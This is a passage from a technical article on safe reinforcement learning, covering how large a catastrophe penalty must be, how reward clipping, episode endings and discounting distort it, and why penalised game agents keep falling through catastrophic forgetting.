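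Their proof uses the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. States outside it are unsafe or irrecoverable. Like Thomas and colleagues, Massiani and colleagues assume an upper limit on the time to failure. As the penalty grows, the value of every state outside the kernel falls without limit, but the value of a policy that never fails stays the same because it never incurs the penalty. Above some finite penalty, leaving the kernel is therefore worse than the worst safe alternative.

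The penalty threshold depends on the difference between the most reward the agent could collect on its way to failure and the lowest value of safe play. The first quantity includes any advantage on the step that makes failure unavoidable. Dividing the difference by the discount factor raised to the number of steps before failure gives the threshold, so the required penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure.

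Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot earns −1 per unit of time on the shelf, 0 once it reaches the far end, and +1 while falling off the ledge, so the task reward alone can make falling attractive. With their shelf length, speed and discounting, the penalty must be about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and, by their formula, about 295 if it lasts five. They conclude that when one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. This favours penalising the last avoidable mistake, if the designer can identify it.

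A second example shows how much the task reward matters. A satellite has to reach a certain distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range. Massiani and colleagues calculated the smallest whole-number penalty that worked for two different rewards, and compared them with a third:

- If the satellite earns 1 for being at rest at the target and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero is enough.
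- If it earns 1 for being near the target at any speed, the penalty has to be 111.
- If it instead pays a cost for moving fast and for using its thruster, the penalty has to be 136.

In the second case, a satellite moving too fast to avoid catastrophe can still earn points as it passes the target. In the third, states from which the satellite could still avoid catastrophe have low value because avoiding it takes speed and fuel. The platform game has similar problems. Coins over the pit reward an agent that can no longer avoid falling in, and a negative reward for every step on the detour lowers the value of the safe route. If the designer can move the coins or remove the negative step reward, a much smaller C may be enough.

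The limit of 290 and the result of Massiani and colleagues are compatible because they use different standards for the best policy. Massiani and colleagues call a policy optimal if it collects the most reward among policies that never fail. In the pit example, the only such policy is standing still. The agent stands still with any penalty above 290, so it is optimal by their standard, and a penalty of 1,000 does no more harm than one of 300. A designer who wants the character to reach the flag, and will accept two falls in every 100 attempts, would call the same agent useless.

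They also assume that outcomes are certain. If the detour in the pit example had no risk, it would be worth 6 whatever the penalty, and the agent would take it at any C above 30. C has an upper limit only because the detour, the safest way to finish, still carries a 2% risk. If that risk were 0.1%, the upper limit would be 5,990.

The choice of C depends first on whether the task can be done without any risk. In a game where the same inputs always give the same result, it often can, and a large C is then harmless in principle. If some risk remains even with perfect play, C has an upper limit. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to hold under random disturbances if there is a region where the agent can stay safe whatever happens. Without such a region, they expect penalties to harm performance.

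They also show that a penalty can't reliably produce an intermediate level of risk. If the designer of the platform game accepts a 5% risk, the agent could meet this limit by jumping in three of every eight episodes and taking the detour in the other five, which would earn 7 points on average. But the agent jumps every time if C is below 40 and takes the detour every time if C is above 40. At exactly 40, every mixture has the same value, so the agent has no reason to pick the right one. In Massiani and colleagues' example, at the one penalty that makes the desired mixture optimal, always failing and never failing are also optimal. They conclude that penalties alone are a poor fit for tasks that allow limited risk.

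Neural networks also weaken the "no harm" result. The proof assumes that the values of safe and doomed states are independent, but a network computes both from the same weights, so a very low value for a doomed state can lower its estimates for nearby safe states. Massiani and colleagues describe whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case as an open question. They note that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

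### The Minmax penalty

The bounds above barely account for randomness, which affects how much control the agent has over whether it falls. Nangue Tasse and colleagues include it in their Minmax penalty. They study undiscounted tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state, and they define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. Such a policy can still fail often if the environment is random enough.

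The formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the longest expected time to reach an ending, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end. The controllability (written K here, since C is the penalty) measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of a safe ending. Each pair of policies has a state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and K is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. K is 1 if outcomes are certain and a safe goal is reachable, and it approaches 0 as outcomes depend more on chance.

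The reward at an unsafe state should then be below

(R_min − R_max) × D / K

or below R_min, if that is lower. This is a worst-case version of the general rule. The reward given up by acting safely can't exceed the range of the rewards times the longest episode, and the risk removed is at least K.

Their four-state example shows how the parts interact. From the start, one action aims directly at the unsafe state, and the other aims at a middle state next to the goal. With probability p, the move from the start goes to the wrong one of the two. With the same probability, an attempt to step from the middle state to the goal leaves the agent where it is. Every ordinary step costs 1, and with p = 0 the reward at the unsafe state has to be below −2, as before. Working out the expected returns for other values of p gives the penalty that is actually needed, which can be compared with the formula:

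| p | D | K | Penalty needed | Minmax formula | Lowest possible chance of an unsafe ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.45 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 20 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | 11 | 12.5 | 10% |

At p = 0.9, the agent waits ten steps on average in the middle state before it reaches the goal. With only a modest penalty, entering the unsafe state would be an attractive way to avoid the wait. The diameter alone would give a penalty of 10, which is slightly too small, so the formula also needs K.

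The 2023 paper makes the stronger claim that any penalty smaller than the formula's leads to an unsafe best policy for every possible task reward. The middle row of the table is a counterexample, because the formula gives 20 but a penalty of 3 already makes the safer action better. In a simpler counterexample, the safe route to the flag also has the most coins, so the best policy is safe with no penalty at all. The paper's plots show the problem too, because near p = 0.5 a smaller penalty that leaves out the diameter still gave safe policies. Nangue Tasse and colleagues say this is perhaps unexpected, but keep the theorem.

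The claim makes sense only for the worst case. In a 2024 restatement, Nangue Tasse and colleagues define the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that leads to safe optimal policies "regardless of task rewards". With a smaller penalty, the optimal policy is unsafe for some rewards but still safe for many others. In this version, D and K give only upper and lower bounds on the penalty. Calculating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large environment.

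Requiring the safest policy regardless of the task can also conflict with doing the task. The theory rules out standing still forever by assuming that a policy that never ends the episode has a return of minus infinity. But many games end when time runs out. If the designer of the platform game counts that as a safe ending, standing still is the safest policy, and a penalty must exceed 290 to guarantee it.

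### Letting the agent set the penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the penalty during training without measuring D or K. Their algorithm records the lowest and highest state values the agent has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty. If the estimates have ranged from −5 to 10, the agent receives −15 for its next violation instead of the game's usual reward. (If the lowest ordinary reward so far is even lower, the algorithm uses that instead.) This corresponds to the Minmax formula with K = 1. In a random environment, accidental violations lower the estimates, which widens the range and raises the penalty.

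*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents this difference between the highest and lowest estimates as the whole method. The method works with any base learning algorithm because it changes only the agent's rewards, and it adds no settings to tune.

The 2023 paper first tests the method on a small grid with lava. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a quarter of its actions were replaced by random ones. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared fixed rewards for entering the lava between −5 and 0, and averaged the results over 70 runs. Agents with small penalties learned unsafe policies, and agents with large ones took longer to settle on a policy. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When the researchers increased the share of random actions, the learned penalty grew and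 the agent took longer, safer routes. The agent still entered the lava more often because it started right next to the lava.

The second test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot had to drive to a goal on a flat surface without touching any of several hazards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues made the task harder by ending the episode at the first collision, with a reward of −1. They added the learned penalty to TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm related to PPO, and compared it with plain TRPO and two constrained methods over ten runs. In the instructions for their published code, they mention only three random seeds. All three comparison methods kept a relatively high failure rate. The learned penalty greatly reduced failures, though the robot's return was also lower.

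Plain TRPO received −1 for a collision, so this result is good evidence that −1 was too small for the task. None of the three comparison methods used a larger fixed penalty, so the result isn't evidence that the learned penalty is better than a well-chosen constant. The lava grid experiment includes that comparison, but on a much easier problem.

The update rule also has a weakness that matters for the platform game. The algorithm keeps the most extreme estimates it has ever recorded, so the penalty can rise but never fall, and a single wild estimate early in training has a permanent effect. Irrecoverable states can make this worse. Suppose the highest estimate is 10 and the lowest is 0, so the first fall gets a penalty of 10. The agent learns that being in mid-air with no way to recover is worth about −10. The range is now 20, so the next penalties are 20, the estimate for that state drops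 to −20, and the penalty rises to 30. The rule doesn't limit this growth as long as the agent keeps falling and its estimates keep adjusting to the new penalties. In a level where even the safest route has a 2% risk, the penalty could eventually pass 290 and the agent would stop attempting the level.

The method also applies only to unsafe states that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and suggest that future work weight the penalty by severity.

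### When falls are rare

These results concern which policy is best for a given C. An agent also has to learn that policy from the falls it experiences, which is difficult when falls are rare.

Suppose a shortcut causes a fall once in 1,000 attempts and earns 1 point more than a route with no risk. By the general rule, C must be above 1 / 0.001 = 1,000. With C = 2,000, the safe route is better by 1 point on average. Now suppose the agent learns in batches of 100 episodes and takes the shortcut in every episode. The probability that a batch contains no falls is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so in about nine batches out of ten the agent sees only that the shortcut earns 1 point more. In the tenth, a single fall lowers the batch's average by 20 points.

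The averages are correct over many batches, but each one is unreliable because the standard deviation of a batch average is about 6.3 points, while the true difference between the routes is 1 point. To reduce the standard deviation to half a point, the agent would need about 16,000 attempts at the shortcut, about 16 of which would end in a fall.

A larger penalty doesn't solve this. Doubling C doubles both the average cost of falling and how much that cost varies from batch to batch. However large C is, the average cost over 100 attempts is only about a third of its standard deviation. Seeing more falls improves the estimate, but the size of the penalty doesn't affect how many falls occur in a given number of attempts.

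PPO can also learn to take the shortcut even when the safe route has the higher average reward, because it limits the size of each update. If only one batch in ten contains a fall, the other nine each make the shortcut a little more probable, and the limit may make the large correction from the tenth too small to undo them.

*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a "safety paradox" in training. As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer examples of violations. The agent's estimate of which behaviour is safe then gets worse, which eventually makes the policy less safe. The paper covers methods with an explicit safety constraint, but a penalised agent depends on the same examples. If the agent has a 10% risk of falling in each episode, a batch of 100 episodes contains about ten falls. Once the risk is down to 0.1%, there is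 about one fall in every ten batches, and the agent has to rely on those few falls to keep its estimate of the danger accurate.

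## How clipping, episode endings and discounting change the penalty

In deep reinforcement learning, the penalty the agent learns from often differs from the C that the designer wrote down and that the calculations so far have used. Before the rewards reach the learning algorithm, the code may clip them to a fixed range, add them up over several frames, or end the episode earlier than the game does. The algorithm then discounts the resulting rewards. These steps can make a large penalty small, and in some games they make falling the best policy.

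### A penalty of 1,000 that arrives as 1

Reward clipping limits every reward to a fixed range, usually −1 to 1, before the agent learns from it. Suppose the platform game gives 1 point per step for moving forwards. With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. A designer who subtracts 1,000 for a fall expects the penalty to be ten times that value. Clipping reduces the penalty to 1 point, a hundredth of the value of moving forwards, and raising C to a million makes no difference. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) encountered this limit in *Trial without Error* when they penalised an agent in *Space Invaders*.

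Some code keeps only the sign of the reward. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2015 version of DQN this way. For whole-number Atari scores, this is the same as clipping, but a penalty of 0.1 would become 1, whereas clipping would leave it at 0.1.

DQN's designers clipped rewards because they wanted the same training settings to work for dozens of games. A point in *Pong* is worth 1, while a ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man* can be worth 1,600, and larger rewards lead to larger changes in the network. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues show in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that doubling the targets quadruples the updates to every layer except the last. When they trained on 57 games without clipping, the typical size of an update varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so a learning rate that suited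 one game was far too large or too small for another.

Clipping also changes which policy is best. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a one-throw version of *Bowling*, in which knocking down one pin becomes as good as knocking down all ten. In practice, this did little harm to most scores because, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains, many Atari games are designed in a way that suits collecting many rewards of any size. In *Time Pilot*, van Hasselt and colleagues even found that the clipped agent scored more in the long run, by shooting at everything that moved. But a penalty for a catastrophe is supposed to be rare and large, so an agent that counts rewards and ignores their size will badly underestimate it.

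The simplest fix is to clip the game's reward first and subtract C afterwards, so that the penalty reaches the algorithm at full size. The network then has to learn from the large targets that clipping was meant to prevent.

This fix doesn't remove a second limit, which is that DQN also clips the errors, the differences between the targets and the network's estimates. In the pit example with C = 100, a successful jump is worth 10 and a fall is worth −100, so with one fall in ten jumps the true average is −1. With clipped errors, a fall pulls the estimate down with a strength of at most 1, while each of the other nine jumps pulls it up with a strength equal to its distance from 10. These balance when that distance is 1/9, so the estimate settles at about 9.9, even with a penalty of 10,000. The estimate for the detour settles at just under 6, so the agent jumps. If the same action always had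 the same result, clipping the errors would slow learning but wouldn't change the final estimate.

### How later agents handle large rewards

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt to replace both kinds of clipping. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, and trains the network on (target − μ) / σ. Whenever μ and σ change, it adjusts the last layer so that the network's estimates in the original units stay exactly the same. Without this adjustment, one unusually large target would change the estimates for every state.

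"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" tested PopArt on a problem much like learning from rare falls. A network had to output numbers between 0 and 1,023, but one example in every 1,000 had a target of 65,535. Ordinary training needed such a small learning rate to stay stable on the large targets that it hardly improved between them. PopArt worked with a learning rate ten times higher and had much lower error. This was a prediction task with no agent, so it shows only that the network can learn from targets of very different sizes.

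PopArt without clipping did at least as well as clipped training in 32 of 57 Atari games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) later used it to train one agent on all 57 games. The agent's median score was 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped rewards. Without PopArt, the same agent's median score fell from about 60% to almost 0% when clipping was removed.

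PopArt rescales all values by the same factor, so it doesn't change which policy is best. But a large penalty can still make the other rewards hard to learn from. If one target in 100 is −1,000 and the others are near zero, the standard deviation is about 100, and a reward of 1 changes the network's target by only 0.01.

Pohlen and colleagues compress the action values instead, with the function

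h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

This compression turns −1,000 into about −41 and 100 into about 10. To compute a target, the algorithm converts the next action value back to normal units, adds the reward, and compresses the total. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this became the dominant way of handling unclipped Atari rewards, and Agent57, the leading Atari agent at the time, used it.

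Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, use a stronger compression in DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

Symlog turns −1,000 into about −6.9 and hardly changes values near zero.

Compression causes a problem when falls are a matter of chance. Pohlen and colleagues prove that their method leaves the best policy unchanged when outcomes are certain. When they are random, the network averages the compressed values, and compression shrinks a rare disaster much more than an ordinary reward. Take the earlier shortcut, with its 1-in-1,000 risk of a fall and C = 2,000, and suppose it earns 11 points and the safe route 10. The shortcut's true average is then 9. The value the network learns depends on the method:

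| Method | Learned value of the shortcut | Learned value of the safe route | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopArt | 9 | 10 | Safe route |
| Pohlen and colleagues' compression | 10.6 | 10 | Shortcut |
| Symlog with squared error | 10.9 | 10 | Shortcut |
| Symlog-spaced bins (DreamerV3) | 9 | 10 | Safe route |

With Pohlen and colleagues' compression, the agent would prefer the safe route only once C reached about 7,150, compared with 1,000 when the network averages the true values.

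DreamerV3 avoids the problem by predicting a probability for each of a set of reward or return values (bins) instead of using plain symlog. The bins are closely spaced near zero and far apart at the extremes. The estimate is the average of their values in the original units, weighted by probability, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of −2,000 contributes −2 to the estimate. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) applied these techniques to PPO, including in a version without the bins, where the critic learns symlog returns by squared error and so would overvalue the shortcut.

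DreamerV3 also rescales returns before it updates the policy. It divides them by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, or by 1 if the gap is smaller. If ordinary returns range from 0 to 10 and only 1% of returns include a penalty of 1,000 for falling, the gap stays at about 10 and the penalty becomes roughly −100. If 10% include the penalty, the gap grows to about 1,000 and a reward of 10 for reaching a flag becomes about 0.01. An agent that falls often early in training would therefore get a very weak signal about the flag.

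DreamerV3 is still a common reference point. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) calls it representative of agents that learn a model, and lists its symlog targets among the features that keep training stable. But DQN-style code with clipping is still easy to find and reuse, so a designer can't assume that recent software preserves large penalties.

### When a fall ends the episode

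When a fall ends the episode, the training target includes no future value, so the agent loses the penalty C plus all the reward it would have collected afterwards. If the character could still have collected 50 points and C is 15, the agent loses 65. If the game instead puts the character back a few steps with another life, the agent loses 15 points and a little time.

The future reward an agent loses when an episode ends can matter far more than the explicit penalty. In the clipping example, a fall lowers the return by 1 point if the episode continues and by about 101 if it ends. An agent with clipped rewards may therefore learn to avoid pits quite well, but mostly because falling ends the episode, so removing the penalty could make little difference.

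Many Atari games give the player several lives, so the designer has to choose whether a training episode ends at the first lost life or at game over. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) points out that DQN, Rainbow and IQN all trained on episodes that ended at the first lost life but were tested until game over.

Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only at game over. They accept that this often makes it hard for an agent to learn that losing a life matters, and that ending episodes at a lost life could teach it to avoid death. But they cite earlier work in which ending at a lost life hurt performance, and they want agents to use as little game-specific information as possible. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduces a software framework for this kind of research, reports that ending at a lost life helped in some of the simpler games. It says the option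 did harm in others because the agent can't learn the true consequences of losing a life. The framework turns the option off by default.

These are good reasons for a benchmark of general ability. They are weaker for a designer who has declared lost lives catastrophic, because that designer is already using game-specific information and wants the agent to treat a lost life as worse than its effect on the score. Ending the episode when a life is lost is a reasonable way to do this if future rewards are positive. But the designer then no longer controls the size of the penalty, which is large for a fall near the start of a level with many rewards and little more than C for a fall just before the flag.

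A third arrangement records each lost life as an episode ending in the agent's memory but lets the game continue, so the agent still practises the later parts. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) compared agents with and without this information and concluded that the two groups' results aren't comparable. A designer who uses either form of the life signal should therefore compare the agent only with others trained the same way.

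### When dying pays

Ending the episode deters the agent only if the total reward it would get by continuing is positive. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes that an agent will try to end the episode as quickly as possible when rewards are negative, as they are in the four-state example above.

Suppose each step costs 1 point, the flag is 20 steps away and worth 10, and the pit is 2 steps away. Without discounting, the returns are:

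flag: 10 − 20 = −10

pit: −2 − C

With no penalty, the agent prefers the pit by 8 points. It goes for the flag only if C is greater than 8. In general,

C > step cost × (steps to the flag − steps to the pit) − value of the flag

If the flag is 50 steps away, C has to be greater than 38. A beginner needs a larger penalty because it doesn't know the way. If it wanders for 100 steps before finding the flag, its return is −90, and falling in at once is better unless C is greater than 88. So when the flag is nearer, a penalty of 20 can make it the best choice for a skilled agent, while a beginner may learn to jump into the pit before it becomes skilled.

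Clipping makes this worse. On the way to the flag, the 19 ordinary steps still give −1 each, but the reward for the last step falls from 10 − 1 = 9 to 1, so the total is −18. On the way to the pit, the first step gives −1 and the second is clipped from −1 − C to −1, so the total is −2. The pit now scores 16 points more than the flag, so an agent that maximises total reward will choose it whatever the value of C.

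The designer can make C larger than the highest total step penalty an episode could reach, or remove the incentive to end the episode early. Making the step penalty smaller helps, and so does rewarding progress instead of penalising time. Returning the character to the start after a fall without ending the episode also helps, because the agent still incurs step penalties until it reaches the flag. Large step penalties can also slow learning. *Return-based Scaling* describes an Atari game with large negative rewards on every step, in which the agent could need 500 million frames before its average value estimate was accurate, because a new network's estimates start near zero.

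### A fall 300 steps away

*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats discounting, like clipping, as a way in which designers train an agent on a different objective from the one they judge it by. For penalties, the difference grows with distance. Suppose the character can pick up 5 points by taking a path that leads to an unavoidable fall 300 steps later, with C = 100 and everything else equal. With γ = 0.99, the fall counts for

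100 × 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9

so the agent takes the path. It loses 95 points overall, but the discounted return is slightly positive.

| Discount factor γ | Cost of the fall at the time of the decision | Value of 1 point per step forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 100 |
| 0.997 | 40.6 | 333 |
| 0.999 | 74.1 | 1,000 |

The second row uses Hafner and colleagues' setting, and the third uses Pohlen and colleagues'. A higher γ makes distant falls count for more, but it also raises the value of a steady reward, so a penalty clipped to 1 matters even less relative to that reward. Training also becomes less stable. Pohlen and colleagues explain that as γ approaches 1, the values of neighbouring states become almost equal, and an update to one can make the estimate for the next less accurate. They had to add a term to the training objective to prevent this.

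The number of steps also depends on how often the agent acts. Atari agents commonly repeat each action for four frames. At 60 frames per second, they make 15 decisions per second, so 300 steps is 20 seconds of play. If the designer removes the repetition and keeps γ at 0.99, the same 20 seconds becomes 1,200 steps, and the discounted penalty for the fall shrinks from 4.9 points to less than a thousandth of a point.

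### The standard Mario reward

*Super Mario Bros.* has a widely used training environment whose reward combines most of these features. According to PyPI's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, the reward for each step is

r = v + c + d

where v is the change in Mario's horizontal position, c is a cost for time passing on the game clock, and d is −15 if Mario dies and 0 otherwise. The environment then clips the total to between −15 and 15.

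The environment measures position in pixels, so the death penalty cancels the reward for 15 pixels of progress on a screen 256 pixels wide. Most of the deterrent comes from the end of the episode, which cuts off future reward. In the single-stage versions, Mario has one life. If he moves 8 pixels for each action the agent takes, the progress ahead of him is worth up to 8 / (1 − 0.99) = 800 points at γ = 0.99, more than 50 times the death penalty. The full game gives him three lives, so the first two deaths don't end the episode and have much less effect.

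An agent that can't get past an obstacle can't earn any more reward for progress, so it scores higher by dying quickly. Mario also dies when the clock runs out. Ignoring discounting, an agent that waits loses a point for every remaining tick of the clock plus 15 for the death, while one that jumps into the nearest pit loses only the 15. A larger death penalty wouldn't help, because it would apply to both deaths.

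Changing d from −15 to −100 has almost no effect because the environment clips the total reward to −15, so any extra penalty has to be added after the clipping. Later code may change the penalty again. In *Backup policies for safe reinforcement learning in Mario*, Folkers used a common wrapper (code around the environment) that adds up the rewards from four frames. If Mario moves 2 pixels in each frame and dies in the fourth, the agent receives 2 + 2 + 2 + (2 − 15) = −7. If the training code then applies Atari-style clipping, this becomes −1, while an ordinary step worth 8 becomes 1.

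The penalty also varies between versions of the environment. Farama Foundation's *MO-Supermario* gives −25 for a death and 100 for collecting a coin, as separate parts of the reward. If a designer simply adds these parts together, one coin offsets four deaths. Documentation can also be unreliable. The description on PyPI defines the clock term as the earlier reading minus the later one, which would be positive for a clock that counts down, but calls it a penalty.

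### Checks before training

A designer can answer most of these questions by making the character walk into the pit and printing the reward the learning algorithm reads after all the wrappers. For DQN, this is the reward stored in its memory, after any clipping the algorithm applies when it draws a batch. If C is 100 and the printed reward is −1 or −7, some step between the environment and the algorithm has changed the penalty. If the code rescales rewards with running averages, the designer has to repeat the check during training, because the same fall can produce a different reward later.

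The designer can then compare this number with typical returns by scripting three episodes, one that reaches the flag, one that goes straight into the pit and one that waits for time to run out, and adding up the processed rewards in each with the γ used in training. If falling into the pit or waiting earns a higher total than reaching the flag, the agent has an incentive to do that instead. In a level with random outcomes, each script needs enough runs to give a reliable average. A designer using compressed values should average the compressed returns too, because the network learns those. For DQN, the designer should also check whether the code clips errors, since reward logs don't show this.

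Finally, the designer should test the end-of-episode flag separately for a fall, a lost life, game over, the end of the level and the time limit. For each one, the target should leave out future value only if the designer wants the agent to act as if no rewards or penalties follow. The time limit is easy to get wrong. If it exists only to keep training episodes short, but the code records it as a true ending, an agent penalised at every step will learn that the penalties stop when time runs out.

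## Why penalised agents keep falling in

Even if the test detects every fall, C is large enough, and the penalty reaches the learning algorithm at full size, the agent will still fall into the pit during training. It may keep falling in long after it has learned to finish the level. The agent has to fall in to learn that falling is bad. Its network can then forget this once falls become rare, and may not apply it to a pit in a new place.

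### Falling in to find out

An agent with no prior knowledge receives the penalty only by falling in, so raising C doesn't prevent the first fall. Saunders and colleagues note that an agent can also learn that an action is catastrophic from experience of a similar one. For example, after several falls at full speed, a network may lower its value estimate for walking off the edge slowly.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) counted how often agents fell into water in a very simple environment. A robot on a small grid has to cross an island to a goal without touching the water, which breaks the robot and ends the episode. At every step, the agent receives its distance from the nearest water, so in principle it has enough information to stay dry from the start. The researchers trained two agents, Rainbow and A2C (a close relative of A3C), for a million steps each.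 Both learned the route, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm had any way to treat the distance as a safety limit, so both ignored it.

To avoid the first fall, the agent needs another source of knowledge. Saunders and colleagues suggest a model of the environment, learned in safe regions, that predicts catastrophes the agent has never experienced. They compare this to chemists, who know to avoid certain chemicals even if nobody has ever been exposed to them. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to robots in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm draws a limited number of possible models of how the robot moves and requires its behaviour to stay within the safety limits under all of them. They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, the robot stays safe throughout learning with high probability, and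 they tested the method in simulation and on real robots. The safety comes from the models and the explicit limits, which a penalty alone doesn't supply.

### A penalty larger than any score

In a game, early falls wouldn't matter much if they soon stopped. Saunders and colleagues tested whether a very large penalty would stop them. They stipulated a catastrophe for each of three games:

- In *Pong*, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game.
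- In *Space Invaders*, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In *Road Runner*, it must not lose a life on Level 1, which mostly happens when the Coyote catches it.

The agent can avoid all of these catastrophes by changing course just before they happen. Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 in each game.

The penalty-only agent had a head start. For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of the slowed-down game and blocked each catastrophic action. After that, the agent was free to cause catastrophes but received a large negative reward for each one. In *Pong*, the penalty was 46 points larger than the best score of the unsupervised agents, and in *Road Runner* it was 15,000 points larger. No later gain could make up for a catastrophe, so the best policy in these two games was to avoid them. (In *Space Invaders*, reward clipping ruled out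 a penalty of this size.)

The penalised agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an unsupervised one, but its catastrophe rate didn't appear to be heading for zero in any of the three games. In *Road Runner*, it sometimes got stuck for a while with a policy that died quickly, despite the enormous negative rewards this brought. Since the penalty in *Pong* and *Road Runner* was already larger than anything the agent could gain, the remaining catastrophes must have come from a problem in the learning rather than from a C that was too small.

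For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained an agent under constant supervision. A human supervised it for the first few hours, then an image classifier trained on the human's decisions, called the Blocker, took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours. When the Blocker classified an action as catastrophic, it substituted another one, and the agent still received the penalty. This agent caused no catastrophes in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*. In *Road Runner*, it died about once every 10,000 frames, compared with once every 200 for an unsupervised agent. It also improved faster than the penalty-only agent and scored much higher.

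### Chance or forgetting?

The agents in *Pong* and *Road Runner* used A3C, which chooses each action at random according to the policy's probabilities. Even a well-trained agent will therefore occasionally pick a bad action, which might explain why the catastrophes never stopped. To test this, Saunders and colleagues measured how often an agent in *Pong* tried to enter the forbidden zone, with random choice and learning each switched on or off. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode, with standard errors in brackets. The figures are for the agent whose actions the Blocker could override, so they count catastrophes it would have caused without the Blocker.

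| How the agent picks actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

Random choice accounts for only a small part of the attempts. With learning on, an agent that always took its most probable action made more than six times as many attempts as one that chose at random. A likely reason is that when an update briefly makes the catastrophic action the most probable one, the first agent takes it every time until a later update corrects the network. Turning learning off cut the attempts by three-quarters for the agent that chose at random, and to zero for the other.

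Saunders and colleagues conclude that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned once that thing no longer appears in its training data. They found that after the agent had mastered *Pong*, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between about one in a billion and three in ten. When the probability was high, the agent would soon try the action again, receive the penalty and relearn to avoid it.

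The table is good evidence that continued learning causes the attempts, but less direct evidence about the penalty-only agent, whose rate the researchers didn't break down this way. Both agents received the same kind of penalty for the same choices, so the explanation probably applies to both. The zero also depends on when the researchers switched learning off. If they had frozen the network while the probability was near 0.3, the frozen agent would have made many attempts. A designer who plans to deploy a frozen network should therefore test that exact copy, because one saved slightly earlier or later may behave differently.

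### How a network loses a lesson

A network uses the same weights for every state, so each update also shifts its action values for states that weren't in the batch. In the platform game, running right is a good action on almost every step. Thousands of updates that raise its value on open ground can gradually raise its value at the edge of the pit too, and only examples of falls push it back down. If the agent instead kept its values in a table with a separate entry for every state, a low value at the edge would stay low until the agent went there again.

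These examples become scarce as the agent improves. Take a DQN agent that stores its last million steps and falls once every 100,000. Its memory contains about ten falls, so only about one in 3,100 random batches of 32 steps includes a fall. If the agent goes a million steps without falling, its memory no longer contains any falls. A3C and PPO discard their data after each update, so they get a new example only when the agent falls again. The A3C agent in *Pong* updated its network every 20 steps and attempted a catastrophe about once every 100,000 frames, so more than a thousand updates passed between attempts.

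*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) introduces a simple game called Adventure Seeker to show the problem. The player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. Its position ranges from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right, and its reward on each step equals its position, so it earns more near the top. Each action moves it 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. If it goes past either edge, it falls off and the episode ends.

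Good play only requires going right below a certain position and left above it. A DQN agent soon learned this, but with further training it came to always move right and fell off the top. The reward rises all the way to the edge, so every example except the falls favours moving right.

The same happened in a milder form in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN agent settled at a constant failure rate.

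Lipton and colleagues argue that a large negative reward wouldn't solve this for a typical DQN, because the penalty stops having any effect once its replay memory no longer contains a catastrophe. Adventure Seeker subtracts nothing for a fall, so their DQN agents were deterred only by the loss of future reward and don't test the argument directly. The direct evidence that a large penalty isn't enough comes from *Pong* and *Road Runner*.

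### Intrinsic fear

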